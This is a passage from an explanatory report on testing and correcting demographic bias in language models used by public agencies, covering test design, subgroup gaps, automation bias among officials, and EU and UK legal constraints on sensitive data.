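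Chand and colleagues suggest that side effects occur because a model's representations of these topics overlap. Text about religion often concerns ethnicity, jobs and the roles of men and women, so a change to one affects the others. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but some of these swings may be noise. It had only 78 test items, compared with 976 for race, so a changed preference on four items moves the stereotype score by 5 points.

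The study is weak evidence about current chatbots. The models were small, and only three of the ten were trained to follow instructions, so the 45% is a poor guide to how well instructions work. Critics of StereoSet have found language errors and doubtful stereotypes in it. StereoSet also measures preferences between sentences, so it can't show that correcting a model for race would make its benefit decisions worse for a religious minority. But something similar happened in Amsterdam, where a correction for nationality widened a gap affecting parents.

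### Test data that is too tidy

A test can cover the right groups but have the wrong mix of people. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier studies of bias correction through prompts typically used balanced test data, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. To see whether this mattered, they tested GPT-4o mini's income predictions on balanced sets of 512 people and on random samples of the same size.

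Averaged over eight corrections, all the gaps were larger in the random samples than in the balanced data. The gap in favourable predictions was 138% larger, so a 5-point gap in the balanced data would become about 12 points. The equal opportunity gap was 50% larger, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 36% larger.

A test set balanced so that the same share of each group qualifies can hide a gap in favourable decisions. Suppose a model approves 80% of the people who qualify for a benefit and 20% of those who don't, in both of two groups. If half of each group qualifies in the test, the model approves 50% of each. Now suppose that 60% of one group and 30% of the other qualify in the real caseload. The model will approve 56% of the first group (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) and 38% of the second (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20), an 18-point gap that did not appear in the balanced test.

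The same arithmetic can't explain the larger equal opportunity gap, because that gap compares only people who merit the good outcome, but chance may explain part of it. A balanced set of 512 people contains 128 high-earning women, while a random sample of the same size from this dataset contains only about 20. If a model correctly identified 80% of high earners of each sex, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 percentage points in the random sample and 4 in the balanced set. A balanced test is useful for measuring error rates in small groups, but it is misleading about how many people in each group an agency will approve.

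Test cases can also be unrealistically similar to one another. In *FairFund-Bench*, fourteen models divided $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also described different circumstances, as real ones do. Such gaps don't always appear, however. Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap in hiring, lending or triage when they used disguised tests.

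### Ambiguous cases

Bias may also appear only in certain cases. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how urgently to send the police to invented emergency calls, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). They instructed the models to consider only the incident.

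Each of the fifteen scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. In five scenarios, only one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other didn't mention race. The last five swapped a man for a woman. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with varying greetings and closing phrases, which gave 19,800 ratings in total.

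Six scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, and in these the changed detail shifted the rating by only 0.015 levels on average. The right response was less clear in the other nine, such as when a man left a bag at a subway station or a stranger followed the caller home. The average shift in these nine scenarios was 0.207 levels, about fourteen times as large, and they produced all 34 shifts of half a level or more.

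In Huijzer and Chen's Dutch experiments, bias was also concentrated in borderline decisions. An agency that tests mostly easy cases will therefore underestimate the bias. If 90% of the calls in a test were clear and 10% ambiguous, the average shift would be only 0.034 levels, a sixth of the shift in the ambiguous calls.

Averaging can also hide bias when the same detail has opposite effects in different calls. A Muslim appearance or name raised the urgency rating of the English call about the abandoned bag by 0.385 levels, but lowered the rating of one about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. A few models caused most of the second effect, and Claude's rating fell by 1.67 levels. To stop such effects from cancelling out, Guey and colleagues averaged the size of each shift and ignored its direction.

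These are the average shifts in each language:

| Detail changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The overall averages were nearly equal, but gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin and racial bias about twice as large in English. The Mandarin calls also used Chinese places and institutions, so language may not be the only cause. Either way, an agency that accepts applications in several languages can't assume that a test in English covers the others.

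Fifteen invented calls are a small sample, and repeating them with different greetings doesn't make it much larger. Describing a suspect as a Black man also gives the police a description they can use, and the test had no matching version with a White man. Despite these problems, the difference between clear and ambiguous calls is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of religion, gender and race is less reliable.

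Bias in a decision can also depend on whether it helps or harms the person. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman, then swapped their sexes and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the choice brought something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time when it brought something bad, such as eviction or deportation. A test that covered only harmful decisions would have missed most of this bias.

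### Overlapping groups

Most tests compare men with women and one ethnic group with another, but seldom compare, say, Black women with White women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example of what this can miss. Here it is with 100 applicants in each cell:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
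| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can approve men and women at equal rates, and Black and White applicants at equal rates, while rejecting every Black woman and every White man. Kearns and colleagues found milder violations of this kind when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which reweighting and adjusting decisions often equalised results for single groups but left substantial gaps where groups overlapped.

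In language models too, the average for a racial group can hide bias against some of its members. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article by the researchers who ran the study, describes a test of five models on about 361,000 invented résumés. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than equally qualified White men, and White women 0.223 points higher, but it scored Black men 0.303 points lower. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates as a whole would score only 0.07 points below White candidates, because the advantage for Black women would hide most of the penalty for Black men.

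These differences are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chances of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points. Belonging to two groups at once also doesn't always have an unexpected effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six models played job-seekers of different races and sexes, and race affected their interest in a job about equally for men and women.

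Testing a model on every combination of personal characteristics is difficult for an agency because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability categories make 80 combinations. A pilot the size of Amsterdam's, with about 1,600 applications, would have an average of 20 people in each. If the model wrongly flagged two people in a group of 20, the error rate would be 10%, and one more or fewer would change it by 5 percentage points.

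A standard formula gives the number of people an agency needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the agency needs about 680 blameless people in each group. If one combination of traits makes up 2% of blameless applicants, the agency would need a random sample of about 34,000 of them. If it tested all 80 combinations, about four would appear significantly different from the rest by chance, even if the model were perfectly fair.

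Kearns and colleagues offer a way to search many combinations of protected characteristics. They prove that checking every combination can be computationally very hard, but that the task is equivalent to a prediction problem that ordinary software often solves well in practice. An agency could train a simple program to predict, from protected characteristics alone, which blameless people the model will flag. If the program predicts better than chance on new cases, it has found a subgroup that the model treats differently.

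One definition of subgroup unfairness multiplies the gap in outcomes by the subgroup's share of the population. For statistical parity, the gap is the difference between the subgroup's rate of favorable decisions and the overall rate. A 50-point gap affecting 1% of applicants therefore counts the same as a 1-point gap affecting half of them, since both give 0.005. This weighting makes testing manageable with limited data, but a system could pass the test while severely penalizing a small minority.

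### Real applications to a school district

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, and they transcribed the interviews. As far as they knew, the district didn't use a language model, so the study shows what a model might have done.

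Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants on a scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants succeeded more often, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but they show why an agency should test at the cut-off it will use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the gaps came from bias or from real differences in qualifications.

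Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, by changing names, titles and pronouns. The eleven models slightly favoured women and, in general, minority candidates. In the supplementary results, the gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cut-offs. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They suspect that the gaps come from developers' efforts to correct bias after a model's original training, but they have no direct evidence of this.

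Making eight versions of each application also avoids having too few people in small groups. Only 10% of the real applicants, about 80 people, were Hispanic. If a third of them were men, the district would have had about 27 Hispanic men to study. In the experiment, all 801 applications had a version attributed to a Hispanic man.

The method has limits, however. Gaebler and colleagues replaced applicants' colleges and removed mentions of husbands and wives so that these details wouldn't contradict the new names. The remaining text still revealed a lot about race and sex, but it was the same in all eight versions, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect. Nobody knew which applicants would become good teachers either, so the researchers couldn't compare error rates. To compare them, an agency needs checked outcomes from real cases, and then it faces the problem of small groups again.

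### A sound before-and-after test

Before running a test, an agency should write down which groups and combinations of groups it will compare, which measure it will use, and the largest gap it will accept. Otherwise it can choose whichever result looks best.

Testing then needs two sets of cases. The first should be a random sample of recent files, which shows what would happen to the actual caseload. The second should contain extra borderline cases, extra files from small groups and enough files in each language, with the results reported separately. Both sets should go through the whole system as staff will use it, including the full prompt, the redaction software and the cut-off.

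The agency should run the original and corrected systems on the same files, several times each. It should swap both the names and the proxies that redaction leaves behind. To compare error rates, it needs people to decide the right outcome for each file without seeing the model's answer. If another model rates the text, it should be one that played no part in the correction, because the verdict on whether a correction worked can depend on which model does the rating. The agency should also check accuracy and the total number of approvals.

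In the earlier example of 1,000 matched pairs of benefit applications, the group A version alone lost in 80 pairs before correction and the group B version alone in 20, a gap of 6 percentage points. Suppose the figures after correction are 45 and 25, which gives a gap of 2 points with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the agency accepts a gap of at most 3 points, it can't yet approve the system, because the range extends above that limit. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the range would be about −3 to 7 points. The agency could then truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the gap might be larger than it was before correction.

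An agency can check how sensitive its test is by planting a known bias. Vohra and Ravikiran altered some of their triage rankings to put one group at a disadvantage. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, their analysis recovered 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. They also found a mistake in one of their checks, which had seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 points for Black candidates. They had attached the Black and White names to different applications, and when they compared the names on the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01.

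Test results apply only to the model the agency tested. A replacement may have the opposite bias, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found in hiring, so the agency has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also check a random sample of live cases between tests, because the mix of applicants can change.

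## From the model's output to the official's decision

A correction can make a language model's output more equal, but a claimant's income or care depends on what an official does with that output. Officials may catch the model's bias or pass it on, and they may add their own. Instructions, filters and fine-tuning all act before the official decides, so an agency can't judge their effect on claimants from the output alone.

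### Summaries of care records

Summaries contain no decision to equalise, but they can still influence one by making one person's needs sound more serious than another's.

Rickman (2025) measured this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real records from a London local authority. Between 2010 and 2020, social workers wrote short descriptions of the needs of 617 older people. Rickman used Llama 3 to produce a second version of each description that changed only the person's sex, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length.

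Four models then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, from 2019. Each model was run at six length settings, giving 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly refers to 29,616 pairs, and press accounts repeat the figure.

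Gemma showed the largest differences. These are the number of times some words appeared in its summaries:

| Words | Summaries of women | Summaries of men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma's summaries about men contained only about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than those about women, but they were also more direct. Gemma tended to open summaries about women with a phrase like "The text describes", while it started those about men with the man himself. It also more often described women as coping "despite" their problems.

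In one pair, both summaries described an 84-year-old living alone. Gemma's summary for the man listed "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary for the woman read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man, although the notes described identical needs.

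Few of the differences came from invented facts. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses. Gemma had mostly left out women's conditions or described them vaguely, for instance by reducing delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 to "health complications". An official who checked each statement in such a summary would find nothing false.

A test for negative language would also have been misleading. Gemma's summaries of men scored as more negative on two automated measures of tone, probably because the summaries mentioned more illness. An agency using such a test might conclude that the model disadvantaged men, even though a more negative summary can lead to more help in social care.

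Llama 3 showed no significant difference on word counts, themes or tone. An agency might therefore do better to choose a different model than to correct a biased one, but it would have to test that model on its own records. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material.

These results are weak evidence about the models councils use today. The study tested small versions of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Gemma (7 billion). LSE states that it is unclear which models councils use, so there is no evidence that any council used this version of Gemma. The notes were at most 500 words long, and Rickman excluded any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, for which a good summary might need to differ between men and women.

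Rickman also didn't measure how much care anyone received. Huijzer and Chen had a model make decisions from summaries stripped of group markers and found almost no effect on the decisions. In an earlier working paper, Rickman expected summaries to matter most when the reader doesn't know the case, as when a manager allocates new cases to staff. Meeting the person should correct some first impressions, but Rickman thinks expecting it to correct them all is optimistic. An agency could test how the summaries affect managers' decisions by giving them a randomly chosen version of each summary and asking how urgently they would act.

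### How closely people follow biased advice

Agencies usually rely on human reviewers, such as Nevada's referees or England's social workers, to catch any bias that remains after a correction. This safeguard is weaker if reviewers have automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people with this bias act on wrong advice and miss problems that the system didn't mention. For example, a reviewer of care summaries might miss a fall that the model left out.

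Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased recommendations affect people who choose job candidates. They recruited 528 Americans online and gave them five résumés at a time for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

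Everyone first chose without any advice, then completed three more rounds with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves. One round was neutral, one was moderately biased, at rates taken from tests of real models, and one was so biased that it recommended only one racial group. Because participants picked three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more from one group than the other. For high-status jobs, this is how often the advice and the participants favoured White candidates:

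| Recommendations | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the advice almost exactly when its bias was moderate. They resisted a little when the bias was severe, but not enough to make much difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices when the advice was severely biased against White candidates.

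People complied partly because the candidates were equally qualified. In any single round, a recommendation to interview two White candidates and one Black candidate was reasonable given the résumés, and the bias was visible only across many rounds. A benefits official who reads one file at a time is in a similar position and can catch bias only indirectly, by noticing that particular refusals are wrong.

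Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. Wilson and colleagues found shifts of about 13% in some comparisons, but none was statistically significant on its own. This evidence is weaker than the University of Washington's (2025) report of a 13% reduction in bias suggests.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Each participant decided either alone or with advice from one of two conventional prediction programs, not language models. The "generic" program used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" one used neither. The participants weren't recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job because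 of their choices.

The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The researchers warned professionals using the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

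These results also give agencies a reason to correct the model, because if officials tend to follow advice, less biased advice should lead to less biased decisions. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and participants overrode the program's advice to suit such preferences.

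### Resistance and selective following

Other experiments have found people less willing to follow a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, in which participants made decisions about teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

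This is consistent with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, who compared advice with no advice. People may follow a machine and an expert equally often and still follow both too often.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective following, which means accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no such pattern. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had recently become a national issue. The researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

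In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers with good judgement could therefore correct a faulty system's mistakes, but prejudiced officers could also disregard fair recommendations.

Officials can undo a successful correction by following the model's recommendations more often for one group than for another. Suppose a benefits agency has corrected its model so that it recommends refusing 240 of every 1,000 applicants in both group A and group B. Officials accept 95% of these recommendations for group A but only 80% for group B, and never refuse anyone the model would approve. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, they refuse 228 in group A and 192 in group B, a difference of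 3.6 percentage points. If the gap before correction was 6 points, the officials have restored more than half of it.

How much people rely on advice probably depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, all of which had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Wilson and colleagues' experiment may therefore overstate how closely an experienced caseworker would follow a model.

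Even accounts of the same experiment can give different impressions. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported that the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment largely ignored the advice. A later EU Policy Lab article (2025) emphasised that the professionals were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was fair. Both statements can be true, since people can follow two systems equally often while rarely following either. On both accounts, the professionals did not give the discriminatory system extra scrutiny.

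### Time pressure

Caseworkers have more expertise than online volunteers, but they may have less time. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, according to research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Language models may worsen this problem because their fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable view of AI or if correcting it took extra work. An official who can approve a draft refusal with one click, but must write several paragraphs to overturn it, has a similar incentive to approve the refusal.

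Checking also reduces the time savings that justify buying the tool. Suppose an asylum caseworker needs an hour to read a 50-page transcript and five minutes to read its summary. A caseworker who reads both spends five minutes longer reading than before, though the summary might help them find a passage or write the decision. If managers expect the tool to save 45 minutes per case, the caseworker can't read the whole transcript.

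English social workers have received little help with this problem. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the 39 social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute had widely varying views on how accurate AI transcription tools were and who was responsible for oversight. According to *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026), the institute found that social workers were accountable for using the tools despite a lack of training and guidance. Accountability may encourage them to check more carefully, but they still need time to do so and guidance on what to look for.

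### How biased decisions become data

A biased output can also affect decisions long after an official has read it. Rickman warns that bias in model-written documents may become part of official records. If a summary leaves out a woman's fall, the next social worker may never learn of it. If she then receives less help, her record will show that she lived at home with little support, and a later reader may take this as evidence that she didn't need more.

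Repeated summarising could widen the gap between women's and men's summaries. In Rickman's data, Gemma used about 4.5% fewer physical health terms for women than for men. If an agency made each new summary from the previous one and the same relative loss occurred every time, the gap would grow to about 21% after five rounds (1 − 0.955⁵). Rickman tested only single summaries, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. An agency can avoid this compounding by keeping the original notes and always summarising from them.

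The bias can also enter a new model's training if an agency fine-tunes it on past decisions, because officials will have made some of those decisions after reading the old model's advice. If an official followed a biased recommendation to refuse a claim, the record shows only that the official refused it. The new model then learns the old model's bias as though it were human judgement, much as Smart Check learned from the choices of past investigators. Correcting the old model does not remove these decisions from the data.

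Automation bias can distort the agency's tests as well. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and officials accept all the correct ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. If the agency counts every accepted recommendation as correct, it will report 95% accuracy. The model will appear more accurate when officials check its recommendations less carefully. This is another reason to have people decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

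### When human review corrects bias

Despite these problems, claimants would lose things they need if a model replaced officials. An official can ask a question when the file is unclear, or notice that a claimant is too frightened to give a full account. Wilson and colleagues list other common arguments for human involvement, such as accountability and reasoning that people can challenge. A claimant who appeals needs someone who can explain the decision and has the power to change it.

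Models are also unreliable at some of the judgements involved. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank households for help with homelessness. The same model could rank the same households very differently from one run to the next, and the models didn't reproduce the discretion of experienced caseworkers. Moon and colleagues cite studies of earlier prediction tools in child welfare, in which caseworkers recognised the tools' mistakes and overrode them. Some also altered the information they entered to get a more sensible result, which may have helped the family but would make the records less reliable.

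Review reduces bias only if officials catch wrong decisions, and catch them about equally well for each group. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 240 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 6 points. Of these refusals, 100 are wrong in group A and 40 in group B. The result depends on what share of the wrong refusals officials overturn, assuming that they leave every other decision alone:

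| Wrong refusals overturned | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 240 | 6 points |
| 10% in both groups | 290 | 236 | 5.4 points |
| 50% in both groups | 250 | 220 | 3 points |
| 20% in group A, 50% in group B | 280 | 220 | 6 points |

Officials who catch half of the mistakes in each group halve the gap, even if they know nothing about the bias. In the last row, the officials overturn 40 wrong refusals but leave the gap unchanged, because they are more willing to believe claimants from group B.

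Making a decision before seeing the model's recommendation can make officials more likely to catch its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system when they work in this order. For a benefit claim, an official could record a provisional decision and then compare it with the model's. This takes longer, so an agency might require it only for borderline claims and a random sample of the rest. It can't work if the official's only information is a summary written by the same model, because the provisional decision would already reflect the model's output.

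Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking each sentence of an asylum summary to the relevant passage in the transcript would make checking easier, though it wouldn't reveal facts the model left out.

Officials also need to know when they may disagree with the model. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for better guidance on overriding recommendations, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A caseworker whose manager questions every override may likewise stop making them. An agency could require equally detailed reasons for accepting a refusal and for overturning one, so that agreeing with the model isn't easier.

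To find out whether officials' review is working, an agency has to store the model's recommendation separately from the final decision. It can then compare how often officials override the model for each group, and have independent reviewers judge a sample of both accepted and overridden cases. A difference in override rates doesn't prove that officials are biased, because they may be correcting a model that makes more mistakes about one group. If the reviewers find that officials overturn wrong refusals less often for one group, correcting the model further may reduce wrong refusals, but it won't make officials treat the remaining ones equally.

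## What a public agency can see, change and lawfully do

An agency may know which correction would work best and still be unable to use it. It may lack access to the model's internals, or have no record of which claimants belong to which group. Some corrections may also be illegal.

### Access to the model

The user of a closed model can send it text and receive a reply, and sometimes also the probabilities of the likeliest words. The table shows what each correction requires:

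| Correction | What the agency needs | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instructions | The prompt | Yes |
| Fixed rule applied to extracted facts | The prompt and the reply | Yes |
| Redaction | The case file | Yes |
| Filtering and rewriting | The reply | Yes |
| Adjusted cut-offs | A score for each case, from answer probabilities, a stated probability or repeated answers | Usually |
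| Blending scores during writing | Scores for every possible next word | Seldom |
| Training on swapped copies or preference pairs | A way to train the model on chosen examples | Only if the supplier sells this service |
| Reweighting | Control over how much each training error counts | Only crudely, by choosing examples |
| Editing activations | The activations | No |
| Editing weights or unlearning | The weights | No |

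Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues note in *Bias Mitigation Methods* (2024) that corrections designed for a specific type of model can work better than those that suit any model, but an agency can't use them without access to the model. The edit to activations that Karvonen and Marks tested kept gaps small where instructions had failed, yet the Home Office couldn't apply it to GPT-4o. An agency could instead run an open model on its own computers, which would give it access to everything in the table. But it would need staff who can run the model, and would have to check that the model does the casework just as well.

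EU law will give some agencies a stronger claim on their suppliers. Under the AI Act, an agency that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a chatbot to assess benefit claims, takes on the legal duties of a provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists what the original supplier must then provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and targeted technical access for testing. The list doesn't mention weights or activations, and a supplier can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

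### The duty to check a supplier's system

British public authorities must consider bias even in systems they can't inspect. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The leading case on how this applies to purchased software is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

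Ed Bridges, a Cardiff campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The supplier wouldn't disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court ruled that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out, through its own or independent tests, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force couldn't delegate that duty, even if the supplier's secrecy was understandable.

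The force also argued that an officer checked each match before anyone intervened. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for testing, partly because people also make mistakes when recognising faces. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch a language model's bias would be open to the same objection.

The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so a police force that had tested the software properly and found a small gap might have complied. A supplier's secrecy is a poor excuse for not testing, because a council using a closed language model can run counterfactual tests without seeing any training data.

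### Missing records

An agency needs to know which group each claimant belongs to if it wants to compare error rates, set separate cut-offs or reweight data. It doesn't need this for a counterfactual test, because it writes the group into the file itself. Waller and colleagues give several reasons why organisations lack data on people's groups. Collecting it costs money, people don't always answer, and some organisations wrongly believe the law forbids them to use such data to check their systems.

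The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so an agency can test for bias on these more easily. The UK has kept similar categories.

The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The European Union's stated reasons include the risk that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools will shut some groups out of public services.

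The use must be strictly necessary, and the agency must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the agency documents that access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The agency deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
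- The agency records why it needed the data.

The first condition appears to rule out using claimants' real ethnicity when a counterfactual test on invented files would be enough. The agency has a stronger case for using it to compare false positive rates, because that comparison requires data on real people with known outcomes. The deletion rule could cause trouble when a supplier replaces its model, because the agency would have to test again after deleting the data. The ban on sharing could also make it hard to use an outside auditor.

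Article 4a permits users of high-risk systems to carry out these checks but doesn't require them to. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that sensitive data continue to be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

An agency without records might estimate each person's group from their name or address. Waller and colleagues warn that the estimate may itself be discriminatory. It may also count as sensitive data under EU law, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this category includes information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation.

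Estimating people's group membership also distorts the measured gap. Suppose a model flags 15% of blameless people in group A and 10% in group B, and the groups are equal in size. If software guesses the group correctly for 80% of each, then 80% of the people it labels A belong to A and 20% belong to B. The measured rate is 14% for those labelled A (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10) and 11% for those labelled B. The measured gap is therefore 3 points, while the true gap is 5.

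If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, then:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

Here a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the share of people labelled B who really belong to B. In the example, a + b − 1 is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so a true gap of 5 is measured as 0.6 × 5 = 3. An agency that knew a and b could recover the true gap by dividing 3 by 0.6.

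The distortion is worse for small groups. Suppose 100 of 2,000 blameless people belong to group A, and the software correctly labels 80 of them as A but also labels 190 of the other 1,900 as A. Only about 30% of the people labelled A belong to it, and a true 5-point gap between A and everyone else would appear as about 1.4 points.

Estimation can also exaggerate a gap, because the language model may react to the same names that the software uses. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in group A have distinctive names, and the model wrongly flags 20% of them, but only 10% of the other 400 and 10% of group B. The true rates are 16% for A and 10% for B, a gap of 6 points. If the software labels only people with distinctive names as A, the measured rates will be 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 points. The formula no longer holds, so the agency can't correct the figure without knowing some people's real group.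 Asking a random sample of claimants would help if enough of them answered.

### When a correction is itself discrimination

Waller and colleagues illustrate the legal problem with an example in which ten men and ten women apply for six interviews. A model selects four men and two women, and a correction changes this to three of each, so one man loses his interview because of his sex.

The legal risk is greatest when the agency uses a person's own group to decide their case, as it does when it sets separate cut-offs for each group or automatically approves borderline applicants from one group. Redaction and anti-bias instructions don't do this. Reweighting uses the groups of past claimants, but the trained model then applies the same rule to every new claimant. The risk also depends on the reason for the gap between groups. Removing the effect of a name on how a model treats otherwise identical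 files moves the agency towards equal treatment, but closing a gap that comes from different base rates means treating people with the same score differently.

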